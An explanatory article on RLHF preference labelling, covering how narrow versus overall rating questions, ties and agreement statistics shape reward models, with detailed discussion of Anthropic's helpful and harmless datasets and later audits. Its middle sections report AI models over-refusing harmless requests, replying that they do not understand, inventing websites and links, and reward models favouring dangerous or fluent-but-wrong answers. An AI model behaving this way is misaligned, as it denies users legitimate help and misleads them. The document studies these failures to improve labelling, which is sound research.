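# Narrow and broad rating questions in human preference labelling for RLHF

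## How a labeller's answer becomes a training signal

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate an AI model's outputs, and their answers determine what the training rewards. RLHF suits goals that people can recognise but cannot write down as a formula, such as a good backflip or a good summary. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long to train simulated robots and players of Atari games. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and it has since become a standard stage in building chatbots.

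A labeller is a person paid to compare or rate model responses by answering a question that somebody else wrote. A narrow question is about a single rule or a single attribute, which is a quality a response can have more or less of, such as helpfulness or harmlessness. With an overall question, the labeller judges only which response is better and decides how to weigh the attributes. The choice of question can reverse which response the labeller picks, and therefore the direction of the training.

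### From prompt to reward

The developer starts with a language model that has already learned to follow instructions by imitating human-written examples. This model writes two or more responses to the same prompt, and a labeller reads them and answers the rating question. The developer stores the result as a preference label, a record that the labeller chose one response over another. The developer then uses the labels to train a second model, called a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Finally, the language model responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

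*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used this recipe to build InstructGPT. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and collected rankings for some 33,000 training prompts. To save time, they asked each labeller to rank four to nine responses at once, since a ranking of four responses yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36. They built the reward model by removing a language model's final layer, which normally produces words, and training the model to output a score.

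The reward that drives the last step usually has a second part. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used

total reward = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives that response, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the language model close to the kind of text on which the reward model trained. It matters because the reward model is only a proxy for what people prefer. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, a plain account of the same project, reports that pushing too hard for a high score eventually made the summaries worse. It also shows how a habit of the labellers can pass straight through the process: they tended to prefer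 longer summaries, and the models converged to the longest length allowed.

### The Bradley-Terry model

A label has no number attached, so the developer needs a formula that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it from the idea that every item has a hidden positive strength, and that the chance of A beating B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as exp(r), where r is the score, turns this into

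p(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers A to B is 50%. If A scores one point more than B, the chance is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or 73%. A gap of two points gives 88% and a gap of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

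Fitting the reward model means choosing scores that make the recorded answers as likely as possible. For each label the loss is

loss = −log p(chosen response preferred to rejected response)

For the pair with a gap of one point in A's favour, the loss is −log(0.73), about 0.31, if the labeller chose A, and −log(0.27), about 1.31, if the labeller chose B. Training adjusts the scores to reduce the average loss over all the labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) fairly summarises the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

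Suppose that 100 labellers judge this one pair, and 73 choose A. The average loss is then lowest when the gap is almost exactly 1. So the gap records how reliably labellers pick A, which is a different thing from how much better A is. If two essays are identical except for one glaring typo, almost everyone will choose the clean one, and the fitted gap will be large. (In practice a pair often gets only one label, and the reward model has to pool evidence from similar pairs.)

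The scores also have no natural zero. Adding the same constant to all of them leaves every prediction unchanged, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted theirs so that the responses labellers wrote had an average score of zero. A high score therefore does not show that a response is good enough. Lambert notes that the chosen response may even be wrong, as long as it is better than the one it was compared with.

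Labellers also make mistakes, even on easy pairs, but the plain formula gives a mistake almost no chance when the score gap is large. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the labeller answers at random. With a one-point gap, this lowers the predicted chance that the labeller picks the higher-scoring option from 73% to 71%. It also caps that chance at 95%, however large the gap.

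### Four kinds of question about one pair

The formula takes a winner and a loser as inputs but doesn't define what makes a response the winner. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives a pair of responses whose winner depends on that definition. The prompt asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks. Response B answers the request, and is more complete and better structured. Designers can ask a labeller four kinds of question about such a pair: about one attribute, several attributes, overall quality, or a list of specific rules.

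| Kind of question | Possible wording | Answer for this pair |
|---|---|---|
| One attribute | Which response is more helpful? | B |
| One attribute | Which response is more harmless? | A |
| Several attributes | How helpful is each response? How harmless is each? | B rates high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness; A the reverse |
| Overall | Which response is better? | A or B, depending on how the labeller weighs the attributes |
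| Yes-or-no rules | Does the response encourage violence? Does it give harmful advice? | Yes to both for B, no to both for A |

Only the overall question has no clear winner, and the labelling instructions can decide it. When Ouyang and colleagues collected training labels, they told labellers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, they told labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A labeller who follows the instructions exactly should therefore choose B in training and A in evaluation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists this conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness among the common sources of error in preference data, and proposes policy-specific guidelines and labels for individual rules as the remedy.

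Real projects mix the four kinds. Dai and colleagues had labellers compare responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and also label each response as safe or unsafe. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. InstructGPT's labellers gave each response an overall rating from 1 to 7, answered a set of yes-or-no checks and then ranked the responses, but the reward model was trained only on the rankings. Stiennon and colleagues also trained on a single type of comparison. They had labellers rate coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality on separate seven-point scales to find out where the finished model had improved.

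### Comparisons, ratings and ties

The designer must also decide whether labellers compare responses or see one at a time and give it an absolute score, such as 5 out of 7. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because people found them easier to give than absolute scores in some domains, and most later work has done the same. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of language models used as judges, argues that absolute scores can miss subtle differences, while side-by-side comparison amplifies unimportant ones such as tone.

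Ratings and yes-or-no answers need their own training methods. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, rescaled ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained a reward model to predict them directly. Dai and colleagues applied the Bradley-Terry formula to their yes-or-no safety labels by treating each label as a comparison between the labelled response and an imaginary one that scores zero, on the border between safe and unsafe.

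Bansal and colleagues also tested whether ratings and comparisons give different results when the criteria stay the same. They told people to consider accuracy, coherence and harmlessness, and collected both ratings and comparisons for 500 pairs of responses. The two forms gave different results for 59% of the pairs. For 14% of the pairs, the ratings favoured one response and the comparison favoured the other. In the remaining mismatches, one form produced a tie and the other a winner. Much of the 59% may be ordinary disagreement between labellers. Bansal and colleagues measured how well one labeller's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half credit where only one side said "equal", and found 63% agreement. Scoring ratings against comparisons by the same rule also gives 63%.

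Their other result is harder to dismiss. They trained one reward model on comparisons and one on ratings, with both sets of labels coming from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, and used each to pick the best of 64 responses. When people judged the picks by comparison, the comparison-trained model raised the win rate against a reference model by 11 percentage points and the ratings-trained model raised it by 5. When people judged by rating, the gains were about 4 points for the comparison-trained model and about 5 for the ratings-trained model, so the comparison-trained model no longer had an advantage.

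Some interfaces let labellers mark a tie, for instance as the midpoint of a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Others use an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and forces a choice. Lambert points out that developers who collect these graded preferences have often reduced them to a winner and a loser before training. Forcing a choice is a problem when the question is narrow. For example, a labeller who must say which of two cake recipes is less harmful has to pick one at random, and the reward model then trains on that random answer.

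When labellers can declare a tie, the developer has to decide how to use it. Christiano and colleagues counted "equally good" as half a vote for each side, which pulls the two scores together, and discarded pairs that the person could not compare. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties in the interface but dropped them from the reward model's training data, which loses the information that the two responses were close. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) extends the Bradley-Terry model to cover ties. The decision can affect a large share of the data, since 31% of the human comparisons in Bansal and colleagues' data were rated "equal".

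### Measuring agreement

Developers check the quality of labels by giving the same item to two labellers. Raw agreement is the share of cases in which the two give the same answer. Among the InstructGPT training labellers it was about 73%. The trouble with this number is that two people who guess will also agree quite often. Chance-corrected agreement measures only the agreement beyond what guessing would produce. A common version is Cohen's kappa:

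kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than guessing.

A yes-or-no question can have higher raw agreement than a comparison but lower kappa. Suppose two labellers compare 100 pairs, each picks the left-hand response half the time, and they agree on 75 pairs. They would agree on 50 by chance, so kappa is (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.5. The same labellers then judge whether each of 100 single responses contains violent content. Each says yes to ten. They both say yes to four and both say no to 84, so raw agreement is 88%. But if each said yes at random one time in ten, they would agree 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% of the time, so kappa is only (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33.

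Other statistics, such as Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1, estimate chance agreement differently, and their results can differ widely. With AC1, the estimated chance agreement on the violence question is 18%, and the score for the same answers is 0.85. Anyone comparing a narrow question with an overall one needs to know which statistic produced each figure.

### What the reward model never receives

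Reward-model training uses the prompt, the two responses and a mark on the winner, but normally not the question the labeller answered. For the serial-killer prompt, a label from the helpfulness question marks B and a label from the harmlessness question marks A, and the two records are otherwise identical. If a developer pools equal numbers of both, the loss is lowest when the reward model scores the refusal and the murder advice equally, even though no labeller judged them equally good. The question has become hidden context, which affected the label but is unavailable to the reward model. Outsiders often lack this information too. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data together with the methods used to collect it.

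Recording the question would not recover everything the labeller had in mind. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that RLHF assumes each person has a preference about a response and that the task captures it. They accept that this assumption often holds when one response is clearly better, but it is less reliable for contested judgments. Labellers can read even a narrow question in different ways. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Asking the same person twice will not expose the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that when labellers disagree for this reason, the developer should fix the question.

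## Asking about one attribute: the separate helpful and harmful datasets

One way to fix the question is to ask about a single attribute at a time. Anthropic did this on a large scale for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). It collected one set of preference labels about helpfulness and another about harmlessness, each with its own instructions and conversations. Researchers still rely heavily on the data. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) reports more than 28,000 downloads a month and over 500 public reward models trained on it.

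### Two tasks and two questions

Labellers chatted with a language model in a web interface. At each of the model's turns they saw two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from that choice. A conversation typically produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, labellers asked for help with any text-based job, such as answering a question or editing a document, and chose the more helpful response. In the harmfulness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful response. When the harmfulness data is used for training, the response they did not choose is treated as the preferred one.

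The interface also recorded how strongly the labeller preferred one response. Labellers who saw little difference could pick a small A or a small B near the middle of a row of buttons. Bai and colleagues left out the weakest preferences, which removed many near-random answers. They weighted the remaining labels equally, so a mild preference counted as much as an overwhelming one.

The data came in three tranches, as better models became available for the interface.

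| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmfulness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A language model before any RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several responses, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | RLHF-trained models, updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |
| Total | | 118,000 | 44,000 |

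About 95% of the harmfulness comparisons therefore involve the earliest and weakest model. Labellers judged the better models' responses almost entirely on helpfulness.

At one point, about 20 people from Amazon's Mechanical Turk had produced roughly 80% of the data. The researchers picked their regular labellers by reading samples of their conversations, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. They did not screen labellers for agreement, and when they later labelled a sample themselves, their choices matched the labellers' only about 63% of the time.

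### Each reward model fails the other's test

To see how far the two sets of labels conflict, Bai and colleagues trained a series of reward models on 42,000 comparisons each, varying the share of helpfulness data from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. The models at the two extremes, which trained on one question alone, did far worse than chance on test pairs from the other question. (Models that trained on a mixture did much better on both.)

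Bai and colleagues published these accuracies as a chart, but exact numbers are available from a later experiment. Tanwar and Atanasova trained reward models on each half of the same dataset, starting from six small language models, and tested them on public benchmark pairs with a known right answer. The figures below are the average percentage of pairs in which the reward model scored the right response higher. Guessing would give 50%.

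| Test pairs | Right response | Trained on helpfulness only | Trained on harmlessness only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refuses | 0.2% | 95.8% |
| Offensive requests | Refuses | 18.7% | 99.0% |
| Safe requests that sound dangerous | Answers | 91.4% | 5.8% |
| Ordinary instructions (easy set) | Gives the better answer | 87.4% | 17.8% |

On dangerous requests, the reward models trained for helpfulness scored the dangerous answer higher nearly every time. A model that had learned nothing about danger would do so only about half the time, so these models must have learned to favour dangerous answers. The models trained for harmlessness made the opposite mistake on safe requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program.

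The two datasets differ in their prompts as well as their questions, so the experiments don't establish that people's judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are near opposites. Labellers who answered the harmfulness question were red-teaming, so they rarely compared two answers to an ordinary request such as help with a cover letter. A reward model trained on their choices learns to score refusing above engaging, even for cover letters, where few of those labellers would have preferred a refusal. Some of the conflict in the table therefore comes from the selection of prompts. Measuring the effect of the question alone requires asking both questions about the same pairs of answers, as Dai and colleagues did.

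### What happens when labellers choose the worse response

Suppose a labeller asks for help with a burglary. One response refuses, and the other suggests looking for an unlocked window. The labeller chooses the suggestion as more harmful, which produces the label the developer wants, in favour of the refusal. But the conversation continues from the suggestion, so at the next turn both responses come from an assistant that has already agreed to help. After three or four turns like this, even the less harmful response may be bad.

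Bai and colleagues chose this design so that labellers could trick the model as thoroughly as possible, which suited the team's other research on harmful behaviour. In early versions of the experiment, labellers had to choose the least harmful response while still trying to produce harm, and some found this confusing and made errors.

The drawback appeared during reinforcement learning. Many of the models trained at an earlier stage of the project gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive. For example, they might recommend therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how easy harmlessness was to learn. A flat "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a red-team prompt, and a model only has to recognise the request as harmful to produce it, whereas helpfulness takes more skill. When they tracked one model's scores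 through training, its harmlessness scores ended up at the top of the range found in the labelled data, while its helpfulness scores stayed well inside the usual range.

Anthropic's researchers would have preferred a "hostage negotiator", their term for a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the person out of it. The model could hardly learn this from their data, because beyond the first turn the comparisons contained few sophisticated responses to harmful requests. In some of their published samples, they gave their model prompts that Google had used with its chatbot LaMDA. Asked how to poison a girlfriend, LaMDA replied that the user shouldn't and asked what the problem was, while Anthropic's model replied that it was just an automated assistant and could not provide the information. Asked how to get rid of homeless people, LaMDA mentioned bad luck and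 mental illness and suggested offering help, while Anthropic's model replied that it did not understand.

Bai and colleagues partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They recommend that labellers in future projects choose the better response at each turn, so that conversations about harmful requests also move in a good direction.

### What "helpful" and "harmful" covered

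Bai and colleagues did not define "helpful" or "harmful". They let labellers follow their own intuitions, hoping that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would make up for the lack of strict checking. The guidance they did give made both questions broader than a single attribute.

In the helpfulness task, labellers chose which response was more "helpful and honest". Under the detailed guidance, the assistant should always be polite and friendly and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, and labellers were to use their overall judgment. Bai and colleagues call the more helpful and honest response the "better" one. Their helpfulness question was therefore close to an overall question, covering honesty, manners and some harmlessness as well.

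The harmfulness question also overlapped with honesty. In a message to regular labellers, Anthropic suggested treating factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. Labellers could therefore reject a response containing a made-up fact in the helpfulness task and choose it as the more harmful one in the harmfulness task, both times because it was dishonest.

The guidance included worked examples of how to combine helpfulness with honesty. In one, a user asks for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A response that quotes $317 for a particular date is terrible, because the assistant cannot know the price. A good response admits that the assistant cannot search the internet, and the best response also mentions that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars. The guidance also warned labellers that the assistant often invented websites, and told them to be very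 suspicious of any link.

Labellers nevertheless often preferred responses with links that did not work. Bai and colleagues say such links are probably one of the simplest lies to debunk, but they had not expected labellers to do much fact-checking. A labeller could see at a glance that a link looked useful but had to click it to find out that it was dead. Because one question covered both helpfulness and honesty, nobody can tell from the label alone that the labeller rewarded apparent helpfulness over honesty.

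The reward model had a similar weakness. It chose correctly in 86% of a separate set of test comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, but its three confident mistakes all concerned honesty. In the worst one, a user asks how American presidential elections work. The reward model strongly preferred a fluent explanation with subtle errors, including the wrong number of electors, to an admission of not knowing. People had written both responses, so the responses may have been unlike anything in the training data. After RLHF, the larger models did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, so the instruction about honesty probably did some good.

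### What auditors found in the labels

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, examined the preferred responses in the harmfulness data. They read 400 conversations to develop categories, then sorted a random sample of about 4,200 by hand, a tenth of the total they were studying.

| Category | What the winning response does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains why the subject is harmful | 11.8% |
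| Unhelpful | Fails to perform: talks nonsense, repeats the request or doesn't understand it | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the harmful request or expresses a harmful opinion | 43.7% |

A winning response only has to be better than the one it was compared with, so these percentages are not error rates. But a pair of harmful responses contains no example of a good answer, and when labellers prefer a confused response to a harmful one, the reward model learns to give confusion a higher score. This may be why Anthropic's model produced a response claiming not to understand the question about homeless people.

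Chehbouni and colleagues also found that labellers had very different ideas of harm. Some asked about violent crimes, while others asked what the assistant would write in alphabet soup or whether time only flows forward. All of these count equally in training. Names of groups were also unevenly spread, with "Muslim" and "Jewish" appearing more often in the harmfulness data, and "old", "young" and "American" in the helpfulness data. When Chehbouni and colleagues trained language models on the dataset, the models refused harmless requests too often, and more so for some demographic groups than for others. If a word appears mainly in conversations where labellers preferred the refusal, a model can easily learn to refuse because of the word itself.

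In a larger audit, *Elephant in the Room*, Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 judge each pair four times without using the original labels. Across about 76,000 training pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the labeller on 68% and disagreed on 27%. The remaining pairs were too close to call, had a toxic winner, or contained empty or identical responses. In the test set from the harmfulness task, GPT-4 agreed with only 35% of the labels and disagreed with 21%. Liu and colleagues classified 39% of the pairs in this set as toxic, close to the 43.7% that Chehbouni and colleagues counted by hand.

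The disagreements are weaker evidence that the labellers were wrong. GPT-4 had instructions to value helpfulness and harmlessness equally, so it answered a different question from theirs. The prompt template also placed the labeller's choice first in every pair, so any tendency of GPT-4 to favour one position would distort the count.

Comparing the three helpfulness tranches is more informative because GPT-4 judged them all in the same way. Among pairs with a clear verdict, it agreed with the labeller on 76% in the base tranche, 68% in the rejection-sampling tranche and 55% in the online tranche. The accuracy of Bai and colleagues' own reward model fell less across the same tranches, from 74% to 70% to 67%. The simplest explanation is that better models produce pairs of good responses, and it is harder to say which of two good responses is more helpful.

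Other audits classify the content of the conversations. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) assigned 6,501 items from the dataset to categories of human values. Information seeking accounted for 37%, wisdom and knowledge for 31%, and justice and rights for 3%. They then trained a classifier to sort the whole dataset, and the proportions were almost identical among winning and losing responses. Wisdom and knowledge, for example, made up 33.8% of the winners and 33.7% of the losers.

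Labellers may still have cared about values. The two responses in a pair follow the same conversation, and the classifier could read at most 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so in a long exchange it may have reached its limit before the responses began to differ. Its results are better evidence of what labellers talked about than of what they preferred. Obi and colleagues also read individual cases and found that some of the preferred responses were indefensible, including one that played along with a question about how to make society less beneficial to women.

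To study the preferences themselves, it makes more sense to look for features that distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones. *Dataset Featurization*, a 2025 analysis of such features, used a linear model to predict the labels from 50 descriptions of the text. Educational content had the largest positive weight (0.283). Clear, distinct sections also had a positive weight (0.206), while implying a misunderstanding had a negative one (−0.215). Clear sections may well make an answer more useful, but a labeller can also notice them without checking whether the answer is right.

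### Seeming helpful and being helpful

The labellers had written the requests themselves, so they knew what they wanted, which helped them judge helpfulness. But they chose a response during the conversation, usually before they could have followed a recipe or acted on advice, so their labels record how helpful the response seemed at that moment.

Reward models trained on such labels can favour responses that only look helpful. Tanwar and Atanasova also used test pairs designed to penalise responses that look helpful but are misleading or poor. On three of the four adversarial sets from a benchmark called LLMBar, the helpfulness-trained models chose correctly 21% to 23% of the time, compared with 65% to 74% for the harmlessness-trained models. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against deception. But the harmlessness-trained models also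 chose the worse answer to most of the easy, ordinary instructions, so they may have learned to give low scores to anything that looks helpful, which would also produce correct choices on the adversarial sets.

People can also misjudge help they have used. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Microsoft Research experiment in which 297 workers each wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them plan before it produced a draft. It asked for the message, the intended reader and the goal, then offered choices about how to break up the task. The other half used the same underlying model in an ordinary chat window.

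The planning version led to better essays, which GPT-5.4 scored 0.089 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. The effect is small, but human raters who read 107 of the essays saw a larger advantage. Users of the planning version rated the assistant 0.342 points less helpful on a scale from 1 to 5, felt less in control and found the work more demanding. When everyone used the ordinary chat window for the second brief, those who had planned before still wrote slightly better essays.

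Kewenig and colleagues connect this to earlier findings in education and programming. Students in active classes learn more but feel that they learn less, and in one experiment experienced software developers believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Ratings also can't track quality when quality hardly varies. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised their writing with feedback from AI assistants whose manner ranged from highly flattering to objective. Their writing improved by an average of 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and its final quality did not detectably differ between assistants. If people preferred one of the assistants, it was probably not because their writing turned out better.

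Participants in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment rated a whole working session with one assistant, whereas Anthropic's labellers compared two responses, and nobody trained a reward model on the participants' ratings. But the experiment is still relevant to RLHF labelling because "helpful" is ambiguous in the same way in both settings. People who used the planning version spent about 28 minutes on the first brief, and the others spent about 16. Someone who takes "helpful" to mean "saves me time" would be right to rate the planning version lower, but someone who takes it to mean "improves my essay" could not have rated it accurately without seeing what they would have written with the other version.

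## Asking which response is better overall: hidden weights and changed rankings

A labeller asked which response is more helpful must decide what counts as help, and one asked which is better overall must also decide how much each attribute matters. Suppose a user asks which foods to avoid while taking a certain medicine. One response lists every food in dense medical prose, and the other is easy to follow but leaves out two of the foods. A labeller who picks the second response has given clarity more weight than completeness, but the preference label records only which response won.

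An implicit weight is the importance that a labeller gives an attribute, without stating it, when answering an overall question. In the simplest model, the labeller behaves as if adding up

overall value = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × completeness + w₃ × clarity

and picking the response with the higher total. Nobody has to do this sum consciously. Researchers estimate the weights afterwards, by measuring the attributes of many responses and finding the weights that best predict which ones people prefer. Psychologists use the same method, under the name policy capturing, to study human judgment in general.

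The weights can also depend on who the labeller thinks is asking. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* that the better answer to a medical question may depend on whether the user is a doctor. They think that many overall judgments of responses, perhaps most, are what the economist Amartya Sen called "non-basic" value judgments, meaning that they do not apply under all conceivable circumstances. Unless the instructions describe the user, each labeller has to guess who is asking, and that guess isn't recorded either.

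### Ten kinds of error and one score

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) measured what goes into an overall score by asking two groups of labellers different questions about the same 900 texts. The prompts asked for a product description, an answer to a how-to question or a summary of a news article. The texts were responses from four language models (MPT 30B, Falcon 40B and two sizes of Cohere's Command) and the reference texts that came with each dataset, such as a professional's summary of the article.

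One group rated each text from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Their instructions told them to use whatever criteria they thought important, and to imagine that they had sent the prompt themselves. The other group answered yes or no to ten questions about errors:

- harmful or offensive content
- bad grammar or spelling
- acting beyond a chatbot's limits, for example by offering to make a phone call
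- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring a required format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual errors
- misrepresenting information in the request (inconsistency)
- self-contradiction

Labellers saw two texts at a time. Each text appeared once beside a text from each of the other four sources, which produced four judgments of it per group. Hosking and colleagues averaged the four overall scores and took the most common answer to each error question. They then looked for the weights that best predicted the overall scores from the error marks:

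predicted score = baseline − (w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w₁₀e₁₀)

Here e₁ is 1 if the text contains the first kind of error and 0 if it doesn't, so w₁ is the number of points lost for that error. They fitted the weights by Lasso regression, which adds a penalty for large weights to the usual measure of prediction error. The penalty shrinks all the weights and sets the least useful ones to exactly zero.

Six of the ten kinds of error kept a weight above zero, and refusal had the largest. Factual errors and inconsistency also lowered the overall score, but by much less. When Hosking and colleagues left out each kind of error in turn, the other weights hardly changed.

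The four error types with a weight of zero were the rarest, at less than 1% of texts according to Hosking and colleagues, so the regression had very few examples from which to estimate their effect. The zeros therefore don't show that people tolerate harmful content or bad grammar. Rarity also limited the overall effect of refusals. A refusal lowered the score most when it occurred, but labellers marked refusals in only about 2% of the texts, compared with about 6% for factual errors.

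The low weight on factual errors has several possible explanations. The people rating overall quality may not have minded the errors, or may not have noticed them, since only the error-checkers were told to look facts up. The error marks were also unreliable. When the researchers checked some of the texts from a later experiment themselves, they found factual errors in 20%, while labellers had marked 4%. Unreliable marks shrink a regression weight even if raters care a lot about the truth. Whether raters missed the errors or didn't mind them makes little difference to the reward model, because their ratings don't penalise the errors in either case. But it does affect the remedy, because telling labellers to value accuracy won't help if they don't check facts.

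The error-checkers also gave an overall score after finishing the list. In almost every case, their scores correlated more strongly with the errors than did those of the group that rated only overall quality, so answering the narrow questions had affected how they answered the overall one. The ranking of the five sources also differed, although both groups rated the same texts. Falcon came first in the overall-only group, with an average of 3.79 to MPT's 3.76. Among the error-checkers, MPT came first, with 3.77 to Falcon's 3.66, and the reference texts dropped from third place to last. These gaps are small, and some may be due to chance.

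### What counts in more recent comparisons

Hosking and colleagues' models are now several generations old. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) provides a much larger set of estimates, based on votes from Arena, a website where people send a prompt, read responses from two anonymous models and choose between them. The sample has 128,317 votes on English-language prompts from the summer of 2024 and from April to July 2025, covering 105 models.

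A language model, GLM 5.2, scored the accuracy of every response from 0 to 10. Fradkin and colleagues also recorded 13 features of style, including length, headings, tables, emoji and tone. They then fitted a model related to Bradley-Terry, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of these measurements. The weights can vary between users and between prompts. The table compares two responses that differ in only one respect, for a user with average tastes and an average prompt.

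| Advantage of one response over the other | Chance that the user picks it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 instead of 3 | 73% |
| Accuracy of 10 instead of 7 | 57% |
| One standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Contains a table | 54% |

Accuracy counts more than any other attribute, but mostly at the low end of its scale. Users strongly avoid bad answers and only mildly prefer perfect answers to decent ones. The model's estimates also put the attributes on a common scale, where a fall in accuracy from 10 to 7 lowers a response's score by 0.29 points and one standard deviation of extra length raises it by 0.39. A user with average tastes would therefore pick the longer, less accurate response about 52% of the time.

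Tastes vary widely around these averages. The average user likes tables, but 42% of users prefer a response without one. An estimated 16% of users put no weight on accuracy at all. This estimate is uncertain because the model assumes that nobody prefers a less accurate answer. Without this assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer inaccuracy fits the data equally well. GLM 5.2 may also have misjudged answers that are hard to grade. Fradkin and colleagues treated every vote as separate, so some of the variation may come from individuals wanting different things on different days.

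Accuracy matters more here than it did in Hosking and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that Arena's users ask their own questions and sometimes know enough to spot a wrong answer. Another may be that GLM 5.2 found errors that the labellers in 2023 missed. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025), a study of models' explanations of their answers, also lists correctness, plausibility and completeness among the best predictors of which explanation people prefer.

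Length also weighs heavily in ratings. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Crowdworkers in 35 countries had rated responses from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, an extra standard deviation of length went with a rating 5.56 points higher. More lists and headings went with a rating 1.93 points higher, and more refusals or "as an AI" disclaimers with a rating 2.14 points lower. Phrases expressing caution made almost no difference.

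A large weight on length does not prove that people like length for its own sake. Participants in PRISM also perceived longer responses as more factual and informative, so some may have been rewarding information, or the impression of it. A preference for citations is hard to interpret for the same reason. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) finds that people prefer responses that cite a diverse range of sources, and that language models used as judges have this preference more strongly. It reports gains in win rate of 5.2 to 7.5 percentage points for the four judges it tested, although those judges could not look up the cited works.

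### Asking people for their weights

A developer could ask labellers what matters to them instead of estimating it. PRISM offers a way to test this, because participants first rated the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100. On average they gave 90 to helpfulness, 89 to being factual and informative, 70 to creativity and 54 to reflecting their own values. If people know their own weights, those who put factuality first should reward it more than others do when they rate actual responses.

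Chen and colleagues built a simple text measure for each of seven attributes. For example, they counted numbers and capitalised words for "factual and informative", and phrases of caution for safety. People who said an attribute was relatively important gave the matching text measure hardly any more weight than others did. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

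Much of the problem was with the text measures. The count of numbers and capitalised words, for instance, was almost unrelated to how factual a response seemed to participants. So Chen and colleagues replaced the measures with other participants' impressions of each model. This time the stated priorities matched the ratings, in that people who put an attribute relatively high tended to give better ratings to the models that others perceived as strong on it. People apparently have some idea which qualities they value, but we can't predict from a list of those qualities which features of a text they will like.

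The survey did not include length, which carried the most weight. Some participants mentioned length in written feedback, and those who asked for shorter answers gave it less weight in other conversations. But estimating one person's weights takes a lot of data. The median participant had six conversations, and the most useful personal information improved predictions of a participant's choices by only 0.13 percentage points.

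### Same attributes, different winners

Two labellers who disagree about which response is better may have noticed different things or weighed the same things differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) separated these causes in language models used as judges. They gave 21 models about 50,000 pairs of responses. For each pair, they asked which response was better overall, along with 87 narrow questions, such as which response was more specific.

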